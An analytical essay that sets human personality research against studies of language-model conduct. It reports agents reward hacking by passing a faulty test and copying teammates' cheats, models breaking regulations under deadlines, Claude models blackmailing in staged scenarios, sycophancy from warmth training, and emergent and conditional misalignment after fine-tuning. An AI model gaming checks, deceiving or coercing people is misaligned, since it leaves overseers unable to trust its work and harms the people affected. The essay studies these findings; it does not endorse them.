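Many psychologists took Milgram's experiments as proof that situations overwhelm personality. The usual reply is Funder and Ozer's finding that such famous situational effects amount to correlations of only about .40. Bègue and colleagues put the correlation for Milgram's studies at .30 to .40, about the same as Mischel's ceiling for traits.

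The counts in the table allow the same kind of check. The correlation between the experimenter's presence and going to the end is about .40 when the standard version is compared with the one in which he left. Comparing the standard version with the one in which participants held the learner's hand gives a correlation of about .33. The refusal of two fellow teachers had a larger effect, about .55. These effects are strong, but knowing a participant's situation still left a lot of uncertainty about what he would do.

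The situation also did not make people behave alike. In the standard version, all 40 people heard the same orders and shouts, but 25 went on and 15 refused. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when people split evenly, so a split of 25 to 15 is close to the most variation possible. Behavior varied much less in the version in which someone else gave the shocks, because almost everyone took part.

Personality may explain this variation, but the variation alone doesn't show that it does. Milgram tested each person once, so some of those who refused might have obeyed on another day. Bègue and colleagues did find that certain personality traits were related to obedience in the game show.

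### When a model plays a part

A language model can reproduce Milgram's results without itself being obedient. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave a GPT model the beginning of a record about a named participant and had it write what that person did at each voltage. A program filled in the learner's and experimenter's responses. Seventy-five of 100 simulated participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40, and refusals were most common at 300 volts, when the learner began pounding on the wall.

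The model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiments, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new scenario to reduce the role of memorization. But even a perfect result in a new scenario would show only that the model can predict how people behave, not what the model itself would do in that situation.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, came somewhat closer to studying a model's own conduct. They gave six models roles of unequal rank, such as school principal and teacher, and had one character make an unsafe request that the other should refuse. They compared how often the second character complied when the requester was higher in rank with how often it complied when the requester was lower.

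All six models complied more often with the higher-ranking character, but the difference was only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, complied with 9.8 percent of requests from the higher-ranking character and 6.1 percent from the lower-ranking one. These differences correspond to correlations of about .04 to .07, far smaller than the effect of the experimenter's presence in Milgram's laboratory.

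Even this small effect is uncertain. Another language model judged whether each reply complied, and people agreed with it in about 80 percent of the cases they checked, so its errors could be larger than the gap. The results tables also give different gaps for Qwen 2.5 7B, 3.4 points in one and 1.8 in another. A model playing a teacher may also give in to a principal because it predicts that a teacher would. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to show the effect, its compliance fell below half a percent for both ranks.

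### Rules, fines and deadlines

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) left out the human character and had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three had no environmental certificate, cost about $3,000 and delivered in two or three days. The two certified suppliers cost over $5,000 and took at least a week. The instructions mentioned a state regulation, either as a command to use certified suppliers or as a neutral statement that the state had enacted an environmental regulation for such purchases.

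The added pressures included fines and a user with a deadline. The small fine in the table was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule cost less than following it. The numbers are the percentage of recommendations that went to a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine, deadline | The same, with an instruction to obey all laws |
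|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 9 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 0 | 8 |

Gemini's compliance fell after the researchers mentioned a fine, which resembles a well-known result in humans. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that more parents collected their children late after daycare centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Mentioning a fine did not affect several models in the table when the rule was a command, so only some models reproduce the human effect.

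The effect of a deadline recalls Darley and Batson's hurried seminarians. With the neutral wording, a small fine and a deadline, none of the 12 models chose a certified supplier more than 9 percent of the time. The deadline could have little further effect on some models, since the fine had already reduced Grok's rate to 8 percent. But GPT-OSS and Qwen had mostly followed the rule until the deadline was added. The certified suppliers were also the slow ones, so hurry created a conflict between two obligations, as it did for the students whose researcher urgently needed them.

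These results are less alarming than they look because the neutral wording contained no command, so a model that chose the cheap supplier had not clearly disobeyed an order. The models were also choosing toner, and no one was crying out in distress.

Authority had mixed effects. When the standing instructions included a manager's permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. But when a user announced that they knew the regulation and were making the decision themselves, GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier 67 percent of the time, while Qwen did so only 12 percent of the time. In Milgram's laboratory, an authority who insisted in person was very effective at getting people to obey. Some models seem to treat such insistence from a user as a warning sign, but a deadline makes them less likely to comply with the regulation.

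News that another company had been fined also raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 percent. News that another company had escaped an audit reliably reduced compliance in only two of the 12 models.

In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model's reply mentioned the regulation it broke. This resembles the behavior of the men who condemned the shocks as they gave them. Okamoto and colleagues point out that an overseer who reads the replies could catch most such violations.

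### A teammate who cheats

Companions had a much larger effect in a study of reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost always broken a clear rule.

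Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record showing the code its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied by model. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. These increases correspond to correlations of about .77 and .42, so even the smaller one matches the best-known effects in Milgram's studies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With a sample of that size, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent.

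Vaid compares the result with research on social norms, in which people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it and get approval. The effect of the labels supports this comparison, since agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled as accepted in the record than when it was labeled as rejected. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence explained that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

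But some of the effect has little to do with the presence of other agents. A cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. Agents could also still see the method after a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An agent may copy others mainly because it can read their working code, whereas a person who copies a crowd may want to fit in.

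Some forms of dissent reduced cheating. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to two, which resembles the effect of Milgram's two refusing teachers. Once the check had accepted the cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. An honest agent's note in the record that it had abandoned the task made almost no difference, whereas in Milgram's experiment, watching others stop was enough to make most people stop.

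The habit lasted within a session. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent. Most of the influence therefore disappeared when the conversation ended, whereas people carry an experience with them.

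### When safety is everyone's job

Agents can also do harm in a group without copying anyone. In 1968, Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present, and attributed this to "diffusion of responsibility", in which each person feels less obliged to act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar by giving the same task either to one agent or to a team with a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

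In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

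Team members tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, and when they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a fix.

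This is good evidence that harm went uncaught when nobody checked the whole program, but weaker evidence that the agents felt, as people do, that someone else would act. The manager had given each programmer one part to build, so an agent that left the other parts alone was following instructions. The language model that labeled the agents' behavior was also given the outcome of each run. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced what it looked for.

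Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, together with a written statement of the safety goals, brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Telling every programmer to take responsibility or having agents review one another's work did not reliably do so. This fits the human account, in which people easily leave a shared duty to others.

The models ranked differently on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Failures to test and fix the program explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a small gap on one task does not show that a model's teams will be safe on another.

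Resistance to copying may be just as hard to generalize. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The perfect record of the later Opus 5.5 in Vaid's own experiments would suggest the opposite. The models and tasks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a company that chose Claude for its teams because Opus 5.5 reported all 84 faulty tests would still not know whether any member of the team would check the finished program.

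## Whether warmth predicts good conduct

Most users never see how a model behaves under a deadline or in a team, so they judge it by its manner in conversation. Some evidence supports judging people this way. Psychologists have compared agreeableness, the trait closest to a pleasant manner, with how people act when being generous means giving something up.

### Agreeable people are slightly more generous

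Much of the evidence comes from economic games, in which people usually divide real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six such games. Agreeableness correlated at .12 with prosocial behavior, meaning acts that benefit others, often at a cost to oneself.

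In the binomial effect size display, that correlation corresponds to 56 generous people among the 100 more agreeable and 44 among the 100 less agreeable. The estimate is small, but it is precise because it comes from more than 24,000 people. Publication bias probably didn't inflate it much, since more than half of the results in the whole analysis were unpublished. Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), in a smaller analysis also called *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, likewise found a positive link in 15 experiments. Outside the games, *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via Social Self-Efficacy* cites studies in which agreeable people were more likely to volunteer and to donate money.

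A single game is a single act, so Epstein's point about averaging applies. People's behavior in one game correlates with their behavior in another at about .40. If agreeableness is equally related to every game, its correlation with behavior would rise from .12 for one game to about .19 (.12/√.40) for a person's average over very many games, which is still low.

A less familiar trait does better. Honesty–humility comes from a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, and describes people who are fair-minded, sincere, modest and not greedy. Its overall correlation with prosocial behavior was .20, and it varied a great deal with the decision people faced:

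| Decision | Agreeableness | Honesty–humility |
|---|---|---|
| Giving money to someone who has no say | .16 | .26 |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you | .13 | .22 |
| Cooperating when everyone gains but you would gain more by not doing so | .07 | .18 |
| Making an offer that the other person can reject | .08 | .09 |
| Accepting or rejecting someone else's offer | .07 | .02 |

Honesty–humility mattered most when a player could exploit someone who had no way to respond. When the other person can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, even a selfish player has a reason to be fair, so fairness is weaker evidence of character. Thielmann and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the structure of the games. Conscientiousness, which many people would want in an assistant, had no relation to prosocial behavior.

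Agreeableness also combines qualities that lead to different acts. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) divided it into politeness (respecting others and restraining aggressive or rule-breaking impulses) and compassion (emotional concern for others). Their 340 participants played the dictator game. Half also watched another player divide money and could then spend some of their own to compensate a recipient who had received too little.

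In that half, polite people tended to follow the rule about dividing money fairly, while compassionate people tended to pay to help someone whom another player had treated badly. Politeness correlated with fair sharing at .27 and compassion at .14. For compensating the victim, compassion correlated at .27 and politeness at .11. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests, though the difference for sharing would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. Honesty–humility showed much the same pattern as politeness.

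*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports that compassionate people tended to give more when the money was imaginary but not when it was real, while polite people gave more in both cases. One explanation is that an abstract game with a stranger offers little to feel compassion about. If so, the games understate the effect of compassion in ordinary life, where the person in need is visible.

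Politeness and compassion correlate at .54, so each partly predicts the other. But a stranger's pleasant manner may reflect only politeness. The studies also measured traits almost entirely through self-report, so they don't show how well an observer could predict generosity from someone's tone of voice.

### Agreeable people gave stronger shocks

In an obedience experiment, unlike in these games, someone gives the participants orders, and their desire to get along with people may lead them to obey. Bègue and colleagues tested this with the players from the French television version of Milgram's experiment.

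About eight months after the show, interviewers telephoned the 69 people who had played in the three versions where the host stayed on stage. They presented the call as an opinion poll, offered 20 euros and didn't mention the show. Sixty-six people took part, rating themselves on 40 adjectives that measure the Big Five personality traits. The researchers then compared these ratings with the strongest shock each person had been willing to give.

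More agreeable people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of .26), and so had more conscientious people (.34). Extraversion, neuroticism and openness had almost no relation to the shocks. The links with agreeableness and conscientiousness remained when the researchers analyzed all five traits together. People who placed themselves further to the political left had stopped earlier.

Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Agreeable people avoid breaking norms or upsetting others, and conscientious people have a strong sense of duty. In earlier research, agreeableness correlated at .20 with valuing conformity, and agreeable people were more easily persuaded by both good and bad arguments. On the game show, the host expected the player to follow the rules, and refusing meant defying her in front of an audience. Bègue and colleagues cite the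 philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, whose attitude toward his family and friends she called "not only normal but most desirable".

This explanation doesn't show why an agreeable player wouldn't put the contestant first, since continuing upset him too. The host stood nearby while the contestant was out of sight, which may have made her wishes harder to ignore. Politeness and compassion could also have had opposite effects, with polite players obeying the host and compassionate ones listening to the contestant. The study can't test this because its questionnaire gave only one score for agreeableness.

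The evidence is also thin. The 95 percent confidence interval for agreeableness runs from .03 to .47, which in the display means anything from 52 against 48 to 74 against 26. Only about 16 of the 69 players stopped early, so the result depends heavily on how those few people described themselves. If the researchers had corrected for testing even two traits, the link with conscientiousness would have remained significant but the link with agreeableness would not. Even if the true correlation is .26, a repeat with 66 people would produce a significant result only a little more than half the time.

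The study also measured personality only after the show, so taking part may have affected the scores. Someone who had shocked a stranger to the end might later prefer to think of himself as cooperative and dutiful, which would produce the same correlations even if those traits hadn't influenced his behavior. Bègue and colleagues reply that Big Five scores are fairly stable and that any effect of the show should have faded in eight months. Their reply is plausible, but giving the questionnaire before the show would have settled the question.

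One secondary result is hard to interpret. The researchers report that women with a history of political activism, such as strikes and demonstrations, gave weaker shocks. But the correlation is positive (.38), which would mean, by the scoring they describe, that these women gave stronger shocks. The researchers may have reversed the scale without saying so.

Other studies of personality and obedience have had mixed results. Some found that obedient people were more authoritarian, more trusting or more hostile, but a 2012 study of an unethical request found that no standard personality measure distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. In *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience* (2013), Zeigler-Hill, Southard and colleagues had 33 students punish a learner with blasts of noise. The most reluctant students were low in neuroticism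 but felt worst during the session.

Perhaps distress makes people refuse only if they are steady enough to act on it. That would fit Milgram's participants, many of whom trembled but continued. But a pattern that depends on two measures in 33 people can easily arise by chance. A sample that small would also detect a correlation of .26 only about 30% of the time, so it could neither confirm nor refute the finding about agreeableness.

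The French result is therefore a reason to doubt that nice people resist bad orders better than others, but not to expect them to be worse. The much larger body of evidence from games still shows a small positive link between niceness and good conduct when nobody is giving orders.

### Making a model warmer makes it less accurate

Researchers can come closer to changing warmth alone in a language model than in a person. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and then tested whether their answers were still correct. The models were GPT-4o and four smaller ones from 2024.

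The researchers took 1,617 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. The instructions were to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, and people who compared the results rated the trained models as warmer. Then they gave the original and warm versions questions with known answers:

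| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical examination questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates between 4 and 35 percent. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise of 10 to 30 points.

The gap in error rates between warm models and the originals varied with what users said. When users expressed sadness along with their question, warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap was 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects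 them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

Several checks make it likely that warmth itself caused the errors:

- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the damage.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
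- Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- Telling three of the original models to be warm, without any retraining, produced similar errors, though they were smaller and less consistent.

The warm and cold replies may still have differed in other ways. For example, training a model on replies rewritten with hedges to spare someone's feelings may make it vague as well as kind.

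Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. People often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model trained on human writing may have learned the two habits together. People who rate models' replies during training may also reward warmth over correctness. Either cause would explain why errors increased most when the user was sad or mistaken, but would not fully explain the extra errors on plain trivia, where the user had stated no opinion for the model to agree with.

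Warm and original models refused openly harmful requests at about the same rate, which is the most relevant result for predicting misconduct. Warmth training did make the models more likely to tell users comforting falsehoods. The study tested only answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether a warm agent would hide a failed task from a hopeful user. It also compares a model with a warmer version of itself. A buyer comparing different models might find that the warmest is also the most accurate, because its developer did everything else better.

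### A kind character in Milgram's experiment

Making a model agreeable in a different way had nearly the opposite effect. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, had three models continue a story about Milgram's experiment, with a character called "The Teacher". In some versions, they described the Teacher using a string of adjectives for extreme agreeableness or its opposite. They ran each version 50 times and recorded the stage at which the Teacher quit. The story had more stages than Milgram's machine had switches.

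| Model | Least agreeable Teacher | No personality given | Most agreeable Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

GPT-4o's most agreeable Teachers all quit before 315 volts. DeepSeek and Llama showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The result held when the story's introduction was worded differently. Varying the Teacher's conscientiousness made no significant difference, although conscientiousness had the strongest link with obedience among the French players.

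The human and model results are less comparable than Zakazov and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the models fail to behave like people with the same personality. The French players were people with ordinary differences in personality, while the prompts described characters at the far ends of the scale. Nobody knows what an extremely agreeable person would have done on the show. The human correlation is also so uncertain that the true figure could be close to zero.

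The models were also writing about somebody else, so the result shows how a model predicts a character will behave, as with the simulated participants of Aher and colleagues. A model trained on many stories about kind people may overestimate how well they behave, as the psychiatrists Milgram surveyed overestimated his participants.

The text of the runs supports this reading. The most agreeable Teachers worried about the learner, apologized and showed remorse, and the researchers thought agreeableness worked as a label for how good or evil the character was. The same study had models play the ultimatum game, in which a player can accept an unfair split or reject it and leave both players with nothing. More agreeable characters generally accepted unfair splits more often. They went along when doing so hurt only themselves but resisted when it hurt somebody else, as kind characters in stories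 usually do.

Post-training also seems to shape these characters. The later of two GPT-4o versions released a few months apart in 2024 reacted much more strongly to the agreeable description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly answered that it couldn't pretend, so the researchers left it out.

### Why kindness and pleasing come apart

In Milgram's story, stopping is the kind act, and it benefits the learner. The experimenter is only another character, and the model gains nothing by agreeing with him. An adjective such as "kind" evokes everything associated with kind characters in text, including concern for victims.

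If developers reward replies that users or raters like, they reward the model for satisfying the user, who is the only person present in the conversation. Other people whom the reply might affect don't get to rate it. Suppose a model helps a landlord write a charming letter that misleads a tenant. The landlord may rate the reply highly, and the tenant never sees the conversation. This kind of training can make a model courteous to the user without making it similarly concerned for the tenant.

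Ibrahim and colleagues got some of the same errors by merely telling models to be warm, so the difference is not simply between playing a character and being trained. When the question contained a false belief, this instruction made Qwen 2.5 32B up to 14 points less accurate. A warm reply to an unhappy person draws on a different part of human writing than a kind man in a cruel experiment does, and that part includes white lies. So an instruction to be kind can make a model braver or more evasive, depending on whom the situation leads it to be kind to.

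No experiment has yet tested both effects together. Researchers could run the warm and cold versions of the same model on agent tasks in which the user wants something that would harm a third person. The warm version should refuse more often than the cold one if warmth brings concern for others, and less often if warmth brings only eagerness to please. If warmth is just a style of writing, the two versions should behave alike.

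### How much a pleasant manner is worth

Until someone runs such a test, the weight a user should give to warmth depends on how common it is among models that behave badly. In people, a correlation of .12 means that learning someone is warm raises the chance that they are more generous than average from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Warmth may be weaker evidence about models, because developers train nearly all assistants to be pleasant. If 95 percent of the models that would behave well under pressure sound warm, and so do 90 percent of those that wouldn't, a warm reply raises the chance that a model would behave well from 50 percent to only 51 percent (95/185). A curt reply would also be weak evidence of bad conduct, since the newer models in the agent records use less polite wording than the older ones and generally do better at their tasks.

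The evidence that warmth in a model is a sign of care for others is very weak, and comes mainly from stories about characters whom a prompt has already described as good. The evidence that warmth is a sign of eagerness to please is stronger, but it covers one particular failing, letting a user keep a false belief. On openly harmful requests, warmth was only a matter of style, since the warm and original models behaved alike.

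A user can learn more about a warm model from how it disagrees than from how pleasant it is. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on replies that are warm but still contradict the person, such as those of skilled therapists. If a model gently tells a frightened user that a favorite remedy doesn't work, that is some evidence that it will be honest when the truth is unwelcome. It doesn't show that the model would refuse an employer who asked it to change the remedy's trial results.

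## Where people and language models differ as subjects of prediction

A correlation of .30 between two kinds of behavior in people usually comes from measuring a sample of strangers once or a few times. Studies of language models report the same statistic for very different samples. Contreras compared 25 models with one another, while Kocielnik and colleagues computed a separate correlation within each of 11 models, across runs with different settings. Correlations across models and correlations within a single model measure different things and can even have opposite signs.

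### What the correlation compares

Suppose three models each say how careful they will be in a card game and then play it, under three different system prompts. The table gives their stated caution and two imaginary sets of results, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Stated caution under the three prompts | Actual caution, if statements identify the careful model | Actual caution, if statements identify the careful prompt |
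|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |

In the third column, the models' averages are 3, 6 and 9 for both statements and play, so the correlation across models is 1. A buyer who picks the model with the most cautious statements gets the one that plays most cautiously. But within each model the correlation is −1. An operator who already has model C and picks the prompt that produces its most cautious statements gets its least cautious play. The last column reverses both results, so an operator who relies on the statements gets the most cautious play, while a buyer who relies on them gets the least cautious of the three models.

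Pooling all nine runs mixes the two relationships. If b is the share of the variance that lies between models, and it is the same for both measures, then

r(pooled) = b × r(between) + (1 − b) × r(within)

In the third column b is .90, so the pooled correlation is .90 − .10 = .80. That figure alone would not reveal that the statements mislead within every model. If b were .16, the typical share that Zhao and colleagues found for agents' actions, the same two relationships would give a pooled correlation of −.68.

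Language models that imitate people can get this share wrong. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) criticizes pretesting surveys and products on simulated people, each a language model acting out a fixed written profile. In the paper's tests, the simulated people behaved almost the same in every situation, far more consistently than real people do, which would make b higher than in a real population.

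The average correlation of .47 between intentions and behavior in people mostly comes from comparing people with one another. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it with their average of .40 for language models, but that figure describes how runs of the same model differ. The correlation also varied widely between models. Even when questions and tasks shared a session, it was −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and −.73 on the honesty task, where the model's stronger statements in favor of honesty went with less honest behavior.

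Samples of models also contain less information than their size suggests, because many models are related. A developer often releases several sizes and versions trained on much of the same text. Suppose 25 models come from five families of five, and members of a family correlate at .8 on both measures. For estimating a correlation near zero, they provide about as much information as 25/(1 + 4 × .8²), or 7, independent models. A correlation has to reach about .40 to stand out from chance with 25 independent models, and about .75 with seven. Hardly any correlations between words and acts are that high.

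### What keeps behavior consistent

Memory, reputation and self-image can make a person's behavior more consistent even where the underlying trait is weak. After someone lies to a colleague, both may remember it, and the liar would probably like to think of herself as honest. According to Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their acts conflict with their beliefs, and they change one or the other to feel better.

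A language model has the same weights (the numbers set during training) in every session, but it has no memory of other sessions unless a product saves notes for it. Most of the models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested stopped acting on their stated intentions once the task moved to a separate session. Any consistency that remains has to come from the weights or from instructions the sessions share. A model is in one respect easier to predict than a person, because its thousandth session starts from the same state as its first.

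Reputation affects the developer more directly than the model. A company that learns of misconduct can retrain or withdraw the model, but that doesn't restrain it during the session in which the misconduct happens.

Shared weights also change an employer's risk. Suppose each of 100 clerks has an independent 1 percent chance of being someone who would steal given a certain opportunity. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one would steal and almost no chance that all would. If one model does all 100 jobs and has a 1 percent chance of such a flaw in its weights, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy would steal and a 1 percent chance that every copy would. The expected number of thefts is one in both cases, but honest clerks can catch a dishonest one, while copies that share a flaw are poor checks on each other.

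A person also brings the same history to work and to conversation, whereas a model may have learned its habits in the two settings from different material. When Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training might have encouraged it, or training in good conduct might have left a gap. They now mostly favor the third explanation. In their view, that training was mostly chat, so in an unfamiliar agent scenario the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and AI characters in such stories often behave badly.

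To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 14 million tokens (word fragments) of invented stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misconduct in the staged scenarios still fell significantly. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how it wants Claude to behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This supports their explanation, though the stories might also help for some other reason.

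Two smaller findings suggest that a model's habits can depend on surface features that would hardly matter to a person. Conduct in the agent scenarios improved slightly faster when the chat training included descriptions of tools, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests. After training on the constitution documents, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

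### How bad dispositions spread

Training on one kind of situation can change a model's behavior in very different ones. If it never did, good conduct in chat would reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves as an agent. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

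*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in other fields. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than blatantly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The experiments in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a control that is impossible with people, because a person can't be copied and each copy taught something different. The researchers trained one copy of each of four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, on insecure code and another copy on secure code. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models.

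This looks like a broader kind of character than Hartshorne and May found in schoolchildren, whose honesty depended heavily on the test, but the studies measured different things. Training on insecure code could make ten models worse by the same amount in every setting without changing their rank in any of them. The effects of training can therefore spread across settings even when models' behavior in one setting correlates weakly with their behavior in another.

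The spread is also uneven. Betley and colleagues had judged their models mainly on eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, and left out items on the subject a model had been fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 altered models, and scored each behavior as

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

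A score of 0 means no change and a score of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model deceived in 50 percent of its answers before training and 71 percent after, its score is .42. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | .57 | .64 | .44 | .64 |
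| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .45 | .13 | .28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .22 | .59 | .12 | .08 |
| Qwen3 32B | .20 | .33 | .17 | .09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .08 | .43 | .01 | .03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | .00 | .01 | .00 | .00 |

Training made Gemma 4 much more deceptive but hardly changed it otherwise, so someone who tested it only for dangerous content would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

A single overall score hides such patterns. Across the 104 altered models, the rate of bad answers to the original eight questions correlated at .84 with the average change in behavior, so it was a good measure of how much had changed. But among 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than .20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, even though it raised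 discrimination by .18. The models and training settings differed from those in *Persona-Model Collapse*, which may be why the two studies' findings differ on how visible the effect is.

Some of these differences may have causes other than character. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8's near-perfect resistance may come from its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left part of the model untouched. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and six of their eight models belong to the Gemma or Qwen families.

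Attempts to repair a model can leave the bad disposition in place in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with other training data and found that GPT-4o could look better under normal evaluation but still misbehave when a prompt resembled coding work. Every coding-related introduction they tried raised the rate of bad answers. This pattern is close to an if–then profile, and an employer should worry about it most because the standard test and the job differ in the feature that triggers the misbehavior.

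### How good dispositions spread

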